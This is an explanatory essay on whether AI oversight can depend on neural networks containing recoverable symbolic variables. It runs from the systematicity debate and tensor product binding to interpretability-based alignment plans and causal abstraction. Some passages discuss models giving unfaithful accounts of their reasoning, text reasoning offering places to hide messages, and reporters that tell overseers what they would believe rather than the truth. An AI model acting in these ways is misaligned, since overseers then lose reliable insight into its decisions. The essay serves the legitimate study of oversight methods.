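# Can AI alignment rely on neural networks containing recoverable symbolic structure?

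## Symbols, variables and the systematicity argument

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on the goals and limits that their developers and users intend. Much of it is oversight, in which people check what a system is about to do, monitor it while it acts and correct it when it goes wrong. Most advanced AI systems are neural networks, which compute with long lists of numbers and learn their behaviour from examples, so no programmer writes down the steps they follow. Many oversight plans nonetheless assume that a trained network contains something like the parts of an ordinary program, with separate variables and rules that people can find, read and edit.

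Suppose a company lets an AI agent handle its payments, and this message arrives: "Ann has paid Bill, so now send Carol the 900 dollars." Before the money is sent, an overseer wants to read the recipient from the agent's neural network. In a conventional payments program, a slot in memory would hold "Carol", and the code that makes the transfer would read that slot. A slot like this, which can hold different values and is read by later steps, is a variable. Reading it tells the overseer where the money will go, and overwriting it with "Bill" sends the money to Bill. A network that handles the message correctly must also keep Carol's role distinct from Ann's and Bill's, but it is much less clear that it does so with anything like a slot.

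### Inside a network

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has a number called its activation, and each connection has a number called its weight. As *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) describes, a unit's influence on its neighbour is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them, and each unit computes its own activation from the influences it receives. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are correct. The weights then serve the same function as the program in a conventional computer.

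The activations of a group of units at one moment form a vector, a list of numbers with no labels to show what each one represents. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots and AI agents, splits its input into words or pieces of words and assigns a vector to each. A stack of layers then updates all the vectors, one layer at a time. Inside the layers, components called attention heads move information between words. For each word, an attention head computes how relevant the other words are and adds in information from them, weighted by that relevance. For example, an attention head might carry information about "Carol" to the place where the network is about to produce an account name.

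Researchers often study what a vector encodes by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one piece of information from the network's internal activity. For the payments agent, they would collect thousands of messages with known recipients, record the vectors at some layer, and train the probe to predict the recipient from the vector. If the probe predicts well on new messages, the vector contains information about the recipient in some form. This doesn't establish that the network has a variable for the recipient, because the network may never use the information when it makes the transfer, and the vector may hold a separate, unrelated pattern for "Carol receives", "Bill receives" and every other case, with no common slot that any recipient can fill.

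### The argument from systematicity

The doubt is older than language models. In the 1980s, cognitive scientists proposed neural networks as models of the mind, an approach called connectionism. The established view, which its defenders called Classical, was that thinking works on symbolic structure, in which discrete elements are combined by rules that depend on how the elements are arranged and not on which elements they are. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) made the best-known case for the Classical view.

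They compared two toy machines that both infer A from "A and B". One machine writes expressions on a tape and has a single rule, which is to write P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears. The expression "A&B" contains "A" as a part, and the same rule takes "C&D" to "C" without any addition to the machine. The other machine is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The "A&B" node has no part that means A, and the network needs more nodes and another connection to get from "C&D" to "C". The network would also run exactly as before if every node were renamed. Likewise, an overseer who labels a pattern in a language model "recipient" still needs evidence that the model uses the pattern to represent a recipient.

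The argument starts from the observation that speakers of a language who understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had only memorised a phrase book might understand one and not the other, since any page of a phrase book can be learned without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property of speakers systematicity, and they held that it belongs to thought as well as language, so a mind able to think "Ann saw Bill" can also think "Bill saw Ann". They were prepared to bet that it holds for most animal minds, so that an animal able to learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle can also learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

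This regularity needs an explanation. On the Classical view, the two thoughts consist of the same parts combined by the same rule, so whatever can build one can build the other. Connectionist models, as Fodor and Pylyshyn understood them, had only nodes and causal links between nodes. Such a model can represent both thoughts, but it could just as easily represent only one. They concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level where it represents things. An older argument for the same conclusion starts from productivity, the supposed ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. They put less weight on it because a connectionist could deny that finite brains have unlimited abilities, whereas it is harder to deny that people who understand a short sentence also understand it with the subject and object swapped.

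Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, reduce the point to a language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table with four rows handles this language perfectly, and is probably the most efficient way to implement a language this small. Suppose, however, that every mind that speaks the language has all four sentences, never just three. The table cannot explain this, because deleting the row for bRa leaves the other three rows working as before. A grammar with two names, one relation and the rule "name, relation, name" does explain it, because losing bRa would require losing a name, the relation or the rule, which would remove other sentences too. With a thousand names, the table needs a million rows, while the grammar needs a thousand names, one relation and the same rule.

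Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge a weakness in the argument. Symbols do not strictly guarantee systematicity, because one can write a symbolic system with gaps, for instance by adding a rule that only a may come first. But symbolic systems are systematic by default, and a gap requires an extra rule that somebody would have to justify. Neural networks are not systematic by default, though they may become so. The default matters a great deal for a theory of the human mind, which has to explain why no mind has the gaps. It matters less to an overseer, who has the narrower problem of dealing with whatever training put into an existing network.

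The lookup table also matters to the overseer because it behaves perfectly without containing any variable. Suppose R means "pays". The table's four rows give the right response to every payment order, but the table has no variable for the recipient that the overseer could read. To redirect payments from b to a, the overseer would have to find and rewrite each row in which b comes last.

In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) distinguish systematic behaviour from systematic representations, and observe that most tests of networks measure only behaviour. They take a warning from animal psychology, where some animals passed a test of whether they grasp "same" and "different", but later work showed that certain species had responded to how much variety a set of items contained, without comparing the items. Nor does unsystematic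 behaviour rule out systematic representations, since a later component of the network may fail to use them. This is one reason claims that modern networks have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge remain in dispute.

### What the argument leaves open

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks can process symbols, though it is easy to remember them as having denied it. They had "no objection at all to networks as potential implementation models", and one of the routes they listed for connectionists was to treat the network as the machinery on which a symbol system runs. They pointed out that a VAX, a common computer of the period, is also a network of threshold elements that pass excitation around, but is an ordinary stored-program machine at the level where it handles representations.

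Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this concession did not weaken their case about psychology. As *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) recounts, they held that if networks merely implement a symbol system, the networks' internal states have no bearing on psychological theory. For an overseer, however, knowing that some symbol system runs on the network is of little use without knowing how the symbols correspond to the numbers, because the numbers are all that anyone can inspect. According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, such a correspondence must assign a physical state to each simple symbol and build the state for a complex expression from the states of its parts, always in the same way, so that the relation between "A" and "A&B" is physically the same as the relation between "A&B" and "(A&B)&C". They added that there were "no serious proposals" for getting this kind of structure into connectionist models.

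### Smolensky's reply

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist on the connectionist side, wrote that the work in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He agreed that networks need a way to represent structure but rejected the idea that they should merely run symbolic programs. He argued that a network that only implemented a symbolic AI system might be faster and more tolerant of hardware faults, but would be just as brittle as that system.

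The simplest way to turn a sentence into a vector is to give each word a vector and add them up, but the sum doesn't preserve word order. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the sentence "cats chase dogs". If cats is (1, 0), dogs is (0, 1) and chase is (1, 1), the sum is (2, 2). "Dogs chase cats" has the same sum, so no later computation can recover who chased whom.

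The sum lacks binding, a record of which value fills which slot. One could fix this by giving "cats as subject" and "cats as object" two unrelated vectors. McCoy and colleagues object that a network would then have to learn a separate vector for every pairing of a word with a position. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already made a deeper objection to this type of scheme. They argued that if nothing connects the code for John as lover with the code for John as beloved, systematicity is again unexplained.

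Smolensky's solution treats a structure as a set of roles, which are positions, and fillers, which are the elements that occupy them. Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. To bind them, one multiplies every entry of f with every entry of r and writes the results in a table. This table is the tensor product f ⊗ r. The code for the whole structure is the sum of the tables:

T = Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

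For the example sentence that gives

T = f(cats) ⊗ r(subject) + f(chase) ⊗ r(verb) + f(dogs) ⊗ r(object)

This is the tensor product representation. The word vectors are the same as before, and the role vectors are (1, 0, 0) for subject, (0, 1, 0) for verb and (1, 0, 1) for object. T then has two rows, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). For "dogs chase cats" the rows are (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0). The two sentences have different codes, although both are built from the same word and role vectors.

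Smolensky also proved that one can get the fillers back. The condition is that the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. In that case there is for each role i an unbinding vector uᵢ whose inner product with rᵢ is 1 and whose inner product with every other role vector is 0. (The inner product of two vectors is what one gets by multiplying matching entries and adding the results.) Applying uᵢ to each row of T gives

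T uᵢ = Σⱼ fⱼ (rⱼ · uᵢ) = fᵢ

since every term except the i-th vanishes. In the example the unbinding vector for the subject is (1, 0, −1). The row (1, 1, 0) yields 1 and the row (1, 1, 1) yields 0, and the result (1, 0) is the vector for cats. The reading is exact. It uses nothing but multiplication and addition, so an ordinary network layer could do it, and so could a linear probe.

If an overseer mistakenly reads the subject with its role vector, (1, 0, 0), instead of its unbinding vector, the result is (1, 1). This is an equal blend of cats and dogs, and in this small code it is also the vector for chase. Smolensky gives the general rule that, when role vectors are used this way, the filler of role j leaks into the reading of role i with relative weight cos θ · |rⱼ| / |rᵢ|, where θ is the angle between the two role vectors. The leak disappears only when the role vectors are at right angles.

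Exact recovery has other limits. It requires linearly independent role vectors, which need at least as many dimensions as there are roles, though McCoy and colleagues note that reading back can remain accurate in practice without full independence. The proof also assumes that each role has one filler. If a network adds the code for "Ann pays Bill" to the code for "Carol pays Dan", the sum is the same as for "Ann pays Dan" and "Carol pays Bill". Smolensky showed this with pairs of letters, and also showed that a different choice of roles avoids it. If the role is "the one who pays Dan" rather than just "payer", the two sums differ. That choice creates other ambiguities, for example when the same element occurs several times in the same surroundings.

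The tensor product construction answers much of Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. It is a uniform way of building complex codes from simple ones, and a network that uses it to bind any filler to any role can represent "dogs chase cats" if it can represent "cats chase dogs". This establishes that networks can have such structure, but Goodale and Mascarenhas object that connectionist explanations of systematicity have so far always relied on strong constraints that a designer imposes on the network. Nobody imposes tensor products on a commercial language model, although McCoy and colleagues report evidence that trained networks develop something close to them anyway.

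### Three positions

McCoy and colleagues distinguish three views of how closely a network's workings match a symbol system. Eliminativists think the success of networks lets us drop symbols from theories of cognition. On their view, symbolic descriptions may roughly summarise what a network does, but they do not describe the process that produces the behaviour. According to implementationalism, the view of Fodor and Pylyshyn, a network can behave like a symbol system only by containing one. According to limitivism, which McCoy and colleagues trace to Smolensky's 1988 article, networks approach symbol systems as a limit but in practice only approximate them. In that article, Smolensky described a network as satisfying a great many soft numerical constraints at once. At a higher level, the network can look as if it is applying hard rules, but its performance will typically deviate from them.

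An overseer who accepts eliminativism has no reason to look for a recipient variable. If implementationalism is right, the variable exists wherever the behaviour is fully systematic, and the overseer's task is to locate it. If limitivism is right, the network contains something like a variable, but it will sometimes fail to act as one, and it may not be obvious when.

Good behaviour does not show whether a network contains symbolic structure. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) objects that defenders of symbols answer the challenge from deep networks by saying that the networks may implement symbols in some hidden way, but derive no concrete prediction from this. The objection is fair as long as nobody looks inside the network. Once researchers can intervene on internal states, the claim that a network contains a particular variable predicts what will happen when they change it. *Whither symbols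 in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) cautions that language, computer code and mathematics are themselves symbolic systems, which developers train networks to approximate. A symbolic description can therefore be correct about the problem the network solves, while the network's mechanism matches it closely but imperfectly. For example, a payment has a recipient however the network processes it, so needing the word "recipient" to describe the task is no evidence that the network has a variable for the recipient.

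### Four questions about recoverability

Oversight requires symbolic structure that people can recover, not just structure that exists in the network. Recovering it involves four separate questions, whose answers can differ for the same network.

A network encodes the structure of a sentence only if its state distinguishes "send Carol the money" from "Carol sent the money", and does so by combining a code for Carol with a code for her role. A probe that picks out the recipient among several names partly tests for this, while one that only detects Carol's name does not.

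Researchers also need to check whether the network uses the symbolic structure they recover. Fodor and Pylyshyn called a machine Classical only if the physical counterparts of its symbols cause its behaviour, which excludes a system that has symbolic expressions but does not depend on their structure. Researchers can test for this dependence by changing the part of the state that encodes the recipient of a transfer from Carol to Bill. The transfer should then go to Bill, and everything else should stay the same. If the money still goes to Carol, the record of the recipient they found plays no part in the payment.

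Structure can be fully present in a tensor product representation and still be invisible to people. McCoy and colleagues point out that when the vector space is stretched and rotated, a human reader can no longer interpret the individual numbers, although the geometry that a network can exploit remains intact. Undoing the distortion requires a guess about what the roles are. For the string "aba", a network might define roles by each letter's position or by its neighbours. In the payments case, the role could be "recipient", "name after the verb send" or "last name mentioned". All three pick out Carol in the example message, and they may pick out the same name in every one of thousands of similar messages. McCoy and colleagues had to supply their hypotheses about fillers and roles by hand, for tasks narrow enough to make good guesses possible.

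A network may hold a clean recipient variable and still reach its decisions by other means. McCoy and colleagues say their work concerns representations in specific tasks. They leave for future research how networks produce such structure, since networks usually have no operation for tensor products, and how later parts of the network process it. An overseer who correctly reads "Carol" from a variable that controls the transfer knows where the 900 dollars will go. But the overseer may not know whether the agent had a good reason to believe that the company owed Carol money, because that may depend on computation that no one has described in terms of variables.

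## What different oversight plans need from a network's internals

An overseer who only wants to keep the 900 dollars out of the wrong account needs to read one variable, the recipient, at the moment of the transfer. Researchers who plan for far more capable AI systems want more. Some hope to find a system's goal and replace it, and the most ambitious want a mathematical proof of what the system can never do. Their plans depend on symbolic structure to very different degrees. Some of these researchers argue that the structure will be there, while others assume it.

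### Proving properties of an extracted program

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose the most demanding plan in *Provably safe systems*. They don't want anyone to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, as a neural network. The deployed system would be ordinary software that carries a proof that it meets a formal specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. For the payments agent, the specification might be that no money leaves the company unless an authorised person has named the receiving account. Secure hardware would run only programs that came with such a proof.

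Under this plan, developers would train a neural network only to discover algorithms and knowledge that nobody can write by hand. An AI would then turn what the network has learned into code and prove that the code meets a specification, which people would write with AI help. Nobody has to trust the AI that produced the proof, because proofs are easy to check even when they are hard to find. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker written in 300 lines of Python. AI systems have become much better at finding proofs since 2023, so the doubtful steps now are writing the specification and converting what the network has learned into code. It is fairly easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, but much harder to specify "don't drive humanity extinct".

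Tegmark and Omohundro describe two ways to get the code. A system could write down its own knowledge, as physicists do when they state how objects move under gravity, but this might take AGI-level ability and so come too late to help. Alternatively, a second AI could study the first one's weights and activations and work out the algorithm. Researchers have tried this on small networks. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a test in which an extraction tool must recover the sorting method from a network trained to sort lists, given only the network.

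The plan needs a program whose parts can be verified separately. Every network is already a program in the trivial sense that it consists of multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations, but its billions of entangled weights don't divide into such parts. Programmers split large programs into functions that they can verify one at a time, which makes the search for a proof enormously shorter. If a proof of length 2n splits into two halves that can be searched for separately, the number of candidates falls from about 2²ⁿ to 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ.

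The code must also cover every skill the developers want to keep, because the deployed system loses whatever the extraction misses. But it does not have to match the network exactly. If the program replaces the network, a mistake in the extraction makes the product perform worse but leaves the proof valid, since the proof is about the program. An exact match would matter only if the network stayed in use and the overseer wanted the proof to apply to it.

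Tegmark and Omohundro argue for part of what they need. They expect verified code to perform as well as a trained network, because the strength of neural networks lies in how they learn and a trained network is just one kind of parallel computation among many. This is a good reason to think that other software could run the same algorithm, but it gives no reason to think that a language model's knowledge takes the form of an algorithm with separable parts. For that, they rely on early findings that language models share recurring circuits and can sometimes be divided into modules, and on the hope that AI will speed up such research. They also describe the inner workings of language models as "far too messy" for easy verification.

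### Finding the goal and rewriting it

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes a plan that needs much less from the network. (Interpretability is research that explains how AI systems work inside.) The plan applies to an AI that contains a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal as input and looks for ways to achieve it, much as a route planner accepts any destination. The overseer would find this process and the AI's internal concept for whatever people want it to pursue, then set the goal input to that concept. The concept might be human values, the user's intention or corrigibility, which is roughly a willingness to accept correction.

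This plan relies on a variable in the full sense, because the search process has to read whatever is in the goal slot and work equally well when the goal is replaced. Wentworth expects that the overseer will often have to compose the target in the AI's "internal concept-language" instead of finding it there already. That would require knowing how the AI combines concepts as well as where it stores them. The overseer would probably also have to repeat the procedure throughout training, starting when the search process is only partly formed.

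If the plan worked, it would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that a system ends up pursuing a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. The developers would still have to choose the right goal. Wentworth doesn't consider the plan robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be fatal.

Wentworth acknowledges that the concept and the search process are both assumptions. Most of the argument in the replies to Wentworth's post is about the search process. One commenter thought it unlikely because search is slow compared with rules of thumb. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of its skill lies in whatever proposes those plans, and a new goal would not necessarily redirect that part. Another commenter gave the example of changing the chess program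 Stockfish's goal from winning to having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. Stockfish could still search, but its shortcuts for judging whether a move helps to win would no longer apply, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless.

Wentworth answered that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. For example, a maze solver can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the destination as a guide, whatever the destination is. He also took people as evidence that retargetable search exists, citing an acquaintance whose job over a couple of years had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, resolving neighbours' complaints about a party and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The first commenter eventually agreed that a trained system could have the architecture Wentworth described, but still expected real systems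 to be tuned to their training tasks and search to play a minor role.

Both parts are hard to locate. *Searching for Search* (2022) observes that researchers have clear examples of search algorithms but no good account of the wider class, so an overseer can't be sure what to look for. According to *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024), an AI may well have a concept of what people care about, but the concept could be very fuzzy.

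The plan to rewrite a network's goal also can't work even partially with a crude tool for reading the network's internals. The commenter who doubted the search process contrasted the plan with debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. A debater with a crude tool could still tell the judge that its opponent's active neurons are related to making pathogens.

### Reading the world model

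Ruthenis (2023) argues in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that people could align an AI system without changing its goal slot if they could fully read and edit its world model, the part that holds its information about how things are and how they work. On this view, the system's plans and values could stay opaque.

The reason is that people care about things that no instrument measures directly. The company wants Carol to have the money it owes her, but it can only train its agent on records, and the agent might learn to produce the right ledger entry whether or not she is paid. If developers could find the variable for "Carol has been paid" in the world model, they could train the agent on that variable instead. They could also keep only the world model and train a new decision-making component to use it, so that no unwanted goals carried over. Ruthenis even considers writing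 the new component by hand.

This takes what Ruthenis calls "perfect" interpretability, but only of one component. The main argument that people could achieve it is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that the world itself favours certain concepts, so that different learners tend to arrive at the same ones. On this view, the low-level parts of a system are independent of each other once one knows the system's high-level state, and each part carries information about that state. With X₁, …, Xₙ for the parts and Λ for the high-level state, the first condition is

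P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · … · P(Xₙ | Λ)

and the second is that one can work out Λ from any of the parts. Suppose the payment to Carol leaves a line in the ledger, an entry on her bank statement and an email receipt. Each record reveals who received the money. Once an accountant knows that it was Carol, small oddities in the receipt don't help to predict oddities in the statement. The recipient is therefore the thing to keep track of for anyone who wants to predict one record from another, and the same goes for a neural network.

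The argument supports a claim about which information a learner will keep, but provides little evidence about how the learner stores it. The lookup table described by Goodale and Mascarenhas also distinguishes every recipient, yet it has no slot for recipients. Ruthenis cites a theorem to show that world models must exist, but it has the same limitation. It establishes that a system trained to act optimally must keep all the information relevant to its choices, but it doesn't specify the format.

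Ruthenis separately argues that all the concepts in an AI's world model should share a format. When two complex parts of a system work together, the messages between them need a stable structure that both can handle. The AI's planning process might need any fact in the world model, and nobody can tell in advance which facts will matter for which goal. Researchers who deciphered the shared format could read the whole world model at once instead of interpreting it feature by feature. Smolensky's tensor products would be one such format. Ruthenis sees no similar reason for order inside an AI's goals and habits, so the plan avoids them.

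This argument requires a single world model that many parts of the network use, and Ruthenis concedes that the evidence from current language models points the other way. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it answered questions about the tower accordingly but did not mention the tower when asked about Rome. A model that kept its facts about Rome in one place should have done so. Ruthenis suggests that researchers may have overlooked a unified world model in today's systems, or that one becomes useful only at higher levels of ability. For example, an AI that plays chess against someone while arguing with them does better if it connects the two activities, because a heated argument may distract the opponent. Both suggestions are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis difficult to test on any existing network.

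One reader of the post argued that a network can divide up the same situation in many overlapping ways, so it may contain several rough matches for a human concept and give them different weights. The reader concluded that developers would have to shape how the network learns as well as read the result, because its training determines which matches it contains. Ruthenis replied that this would mean the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the post takes as its premise, fails. Ruthenis granted that human values might be that muddled but expected corrigibility, or the idea of doing what someone means, to be more definite.

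Another reader was optimistic about finding the concept of a chair in a world model but pessimistic about finding human values. According to a further comment, a natural abstraction must exist for each concept, the AI must devote enough capacity to learning it faithfully, and people must be able to understand it. Trees and dogs probably meet these conditions, but the plan depends on concepts such as corrigibility, for which all three are much less certain.

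One reader thought the post neglected purposes, since two agents with the same concepts can want different things. Ruthenis agreed that they can, since knowing what a paperclip is does not make anyone want to produce paperclips. The plan is to take the concepts from one system and use them to specify the goals of another.

### Building a world model that people can read

Two years later, Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) proposed avoiding the network's format altogether. It calls for an automatic process that turns a large body of data into a world model written in a symbolic language people already understand, such as Python. Ruthenis compares reading the result to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. That would be hard, but people know how to do both.

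The main argument is that a process that compresses data well enough has to discover the abstractions in it, because the shortest description of the data states each regularity once and reuses it. A neural network is a long description when written in Python, because the program has to specify every weight separately. The best description may need concepts that nobody has yet, but the shortest way to add a new concept is to define it through simpler ones, and a human reader could follow these definitions one small step at a time.

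The argument's weak point is that it concerns the shortest description, which provably no general procedure can find. A real process would have to use a fairly short one instead, and that might be much less orderly. Ruthenis leaves open how the process would work. One of its three subproblems, dividing raw data into samples that share a structure, had hardly been started.

One reader also objected that the agenda would require a nearly complete solution to program induction, the problem of inferring programs from data, and that researchers in that field have used neural networks and hierarchical representations for years. Ruthenis replied that the agenda draws on a different body of theory and does not aim to improve the existing tools. Another reader cited AI researcher Shane Legg's theorem that more powerful predictors must be more complex, and doubted that a model could be both powerful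 and readable. Ruthenis answered that Wikipedia is too complex for anyone to hold in mind, but people use it easily because they look up one article at a time.

Ruthenis also offers people as an existence proof. They understand their own world models by breaking complicated things into parts, so at least one kind of learned world model already consists of pieces its owner can retrieve and reason with. A critic objected that this is false for most of what people know. Cyclists can't explain how they keep their balance, and nearly everyone speaks grammatically, although most people need lessons to learn what the rules are. Ruthenis replied that every ordinary concept, such as "cat" or "tree", is a learned variable that people can retrieve and use, and that these concepts make up everything a person consciously knows, including all of science.

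The examples on both sides are correct, but they concern what a mind can report about itself. A person can retrieve the concept "cat" even if nobody can find it by inspecting their neurons. The human case therefore gives some support to building a readable model from scratch, but much less to the earlier plan of deciphering the model inside a network.

### Getting honest answers about what a network has worked out

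Even if nobody can decipher the world model, people could still get truthful answers to particular questions about it. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, posed the problem of how to get such answers in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the forecast footage will look fine, but the predictor's internal state may contain the information that the diamond is gone. The researchers want to train a second network, the reporter, to use this state to answer the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

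Developers can only train the reporter on cases where people know the answer, and two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those. A direct translator finds the answer in the predictor's state and puts it in human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. The two give different answers when the footage deceives people. Similarly, if someone forged a bank confirmation, a direct translator attached to the payments agent would report that Carol never got her money, while a human simulator would report that she did.

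If the predictor had a variable for the diamond's location, the translator would only have to read it, and a training method that favoured simple reporters would probably find the translator. The Alignment Research Center did not assume that such a variable exists, because it wanted a method that works even in the worst case, where the predictor's concepts do not match ours. The predictor might, for instance, track arrangements of atoms and have nothing that corresponds to "diamond". Translating could then be more complicated than simulating a person, and a preference for simple reporters would favour the simulator. The report describes a series of training strategies and a counterexample to each.

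Under this plan, the reporter only has to be right about questions with a clear answer in human terms, but it must be right about them even when nobody can check. Ruthenis regards a fully readable world model as one solution to the problem.

### Logging beliefs and goals

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes thought logging, a running record of what an AI system believes and wants. Each entry would combine a proposition, such as "the company owes Carol 900 dollars", with an attitude towards it, such as belief or desire. His example log for a chess program lists the goal of winning the game, then the judgement, with a confidence of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

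A thought log must record how active concepts are bound together, not just list them. Chalmers points out that "kill" and "humans" can both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". The log must also distinguish beliefs from goals, since believing that a war has broken out is very different from wanting one. The methods that Chalmers reviews apply mainly to belief-like states, and he finds no obvious way to extend them to goals.

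The log does not need to be complete. A system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so a complete log would never end. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active, the most significant ones, or those that match a query. He would also like each entry to link to the earlier attitudes that produced it. An overseer could then see both that the agent was about to pay Carol and why.

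Chalmers says his programme doesn't require a "language of thought", the symbolic code that Fodor believed minds think in. In a broad sense, even a thermostat represents one temperature and aims at another. He expects the programme to succeed because philosophers have theories of what gives a mental state its content. Most of these theories appeal to the information the state carries about the world, how the system uses it, or both. He admits that nobody has a complete theory, and he expects the work to take decades.

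This weakens the requirement on a network in principle, but less so in practice. Suppose the agent's belief about Carol consists in how it would behave across thousands of possible situations. The belief could then be real even if no single internal state recorded it, but in that case the overseer would have nothing to read just before the transfer. A log can be ready in time only if the network has internal states that stand for particular propositions.

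### Plans that need little symbolic structure

Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and an overseer can read it. The sentences already express propositions, so the overseer doesn't have to look for variables among the activations. But the overseer needs the text to match the computation that produces the answer. Chalmers cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues which suggests that models often give false accounts of why they reached an answer, and he also expects the text to leave out important beliefs and goals. The agent might write that the company owes Carol money and then pay her for some other reason.

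In the replies to the 2023 post, Ruthenis considered going further and having a language model keep its entire world model as text. Ruthenis expected this to fail because the wording would drift from normal human usage, the text would offer many places to hide messages, and there would be far too much of it for people to check.

Classifiers on activations need even less. *Is Interpretability All We Need?* (2023) proposes a warning light that comes on whenever a language model is playing a character with some bad trait. The user ignores the "supervillainy" light if it comes on while the model writes a superhero comic, but discards the text and starts again if it comes on while the model helps to plan a disarmament conference. The light must catch nearly every case, but some false alarms are acceptable.

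A warning light only requires a pattern of activity that reliably accompanies the trait. The pattern doesn't need to have parts, and nobody has to know how the network produces it. Even a network that worked like a lookup table could have such a pattern. But an overseer can't learn from a light for "fraud" who is defrauding whom. Chalmers also notes that correct labels for training are much harder to get in realistic settings than in artificial ones such as board games.

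The Alignment Research Center has itself moved towards a plan that does without human understanding. Its later work looks for formal explanations of a network's behaviour that a computer can use even if no person can follow them. Such an explanation estimates from the weights how the network behaves on average. It starts from the default guess that quantities inside the network are unrelated. For two quantities X and Y, the exact relation is

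E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

where E stands for the average and Cov(X, Y), the covariance, measures how far X and Y vary together. The default guess sets the covariance to zero, and the explanation corrects it wherever the network's structure gives a reason to. Unlike a proof, the estimate can change when someone points out a connection that it left out.

In the vault example, a computer would first find an explanation of why the predictor forecasts footage of a diamond during training, when the diamond is really there. It would then check whether the same explanation accounts for a new forecast. If the new forecast had a different cause, such as a picture in front of the camera, the computer would raise an alarm. Nobody would need to find a variable for the diamond, or even know whether one exists. The plan does require that the network's behaviour has an explanation and that a computer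 can find it with a reasonable amount of computation, and both remain conjectures.

| Plan | What has to be recovered | How complete and exact | Grounds for expecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about an extracted program | Code with parts that one can verify separately | Covers every skill worth keeping; the proof is exact, but the code can differ from the network it replaces | Partly argued, from circuits and modules found in language models |
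| Rewriting the goal | A goal slot and the concept to put in it | Only two items, but close to exact; no partial version | Assumed |
| Reading the world model | The variables of the world model and their shared format | Complete for the world model; nothing about goals or plans | Argued, from natural abstractions and the need for a common format |
| Building a readable world model | Nothing from an existing network | Complete enough to supply the knowledge people need | Argued, from compression and from human understanding |
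| Eliciting latent knowledge | A translation from internal states to answers | Only questions with clear answers, but correct where nobody can check | Not assumed; the method has to work in the worst case |
| Thought logging | Propositions, each with an attitude | The most significant ones | Argued, from theories of mental content; no symbolic architecture required |
| Reading written reasoning | Nothing from the activations | The text has to be faithful and include what matters | Open to testing, with some evidence against |
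| Warning classifiers | A pattern that accompanies the bad behaviour | Very few misses; some false alarms are acceptable | Needs no account of the mechanism |
| Formal explanations | An explanation that a computer can use | Covers the network's normal behaviour | Conjectured; no symbolic structure required |

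## Formal results on when a network implements an algorithm

Several of these plans depend on claims such as "this part of the network is the recipient variable", and a probe alone can't show whether such a claim is true. Under a widely used definition, a network implements an algorithm if the two respond in the same way to matching changes. One theorem shows that almost any network meets this definition unless researchers add further conditions.

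### Matching changes

An algorithm, in this setting, is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. A translation map τ converts the network's internal state into values of those variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every change c to the network's internal state,

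τ(N[c](x)) = A[τ(c)](τ(x))

Here N[c] is the network with the change and A[τ(c)] is the algorithm with the matching change. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating first and then changing the algorithm. The map is obvious at the input and output, where the payments agent receives a message and makes a transfer, but between them it is a hypothesis that researchers have to test.

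They usually test it with interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input and on a source input, copy the part of the state that supposedly holds the variable from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish. The algorithm predicts what the output should be. The interchange-intervention accuracy is

(replacements after which the network gives the predicted output) / (replacements tested)

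Geiger and colleagues expect a perfect match to be rare in networks trained on complex data, so researchers use the score to measure how closely the algorithm approximates the network.

Suppose a network receives four objects w, x, y and z and must decide whether (w = x) has the same truth value as (y = z). The natural algorithm computes the variables "w = x" and "y = z", then compares them. On the base input A, A, B, C, the first variable is true and the second is false, so the answer is false. On the source input D, E, F, F, the first is false and the second is true, so the answer is again false. If researchers copy "w = x" from the source run into the base run, the algorithm compares false with false, and the answer becomes true.

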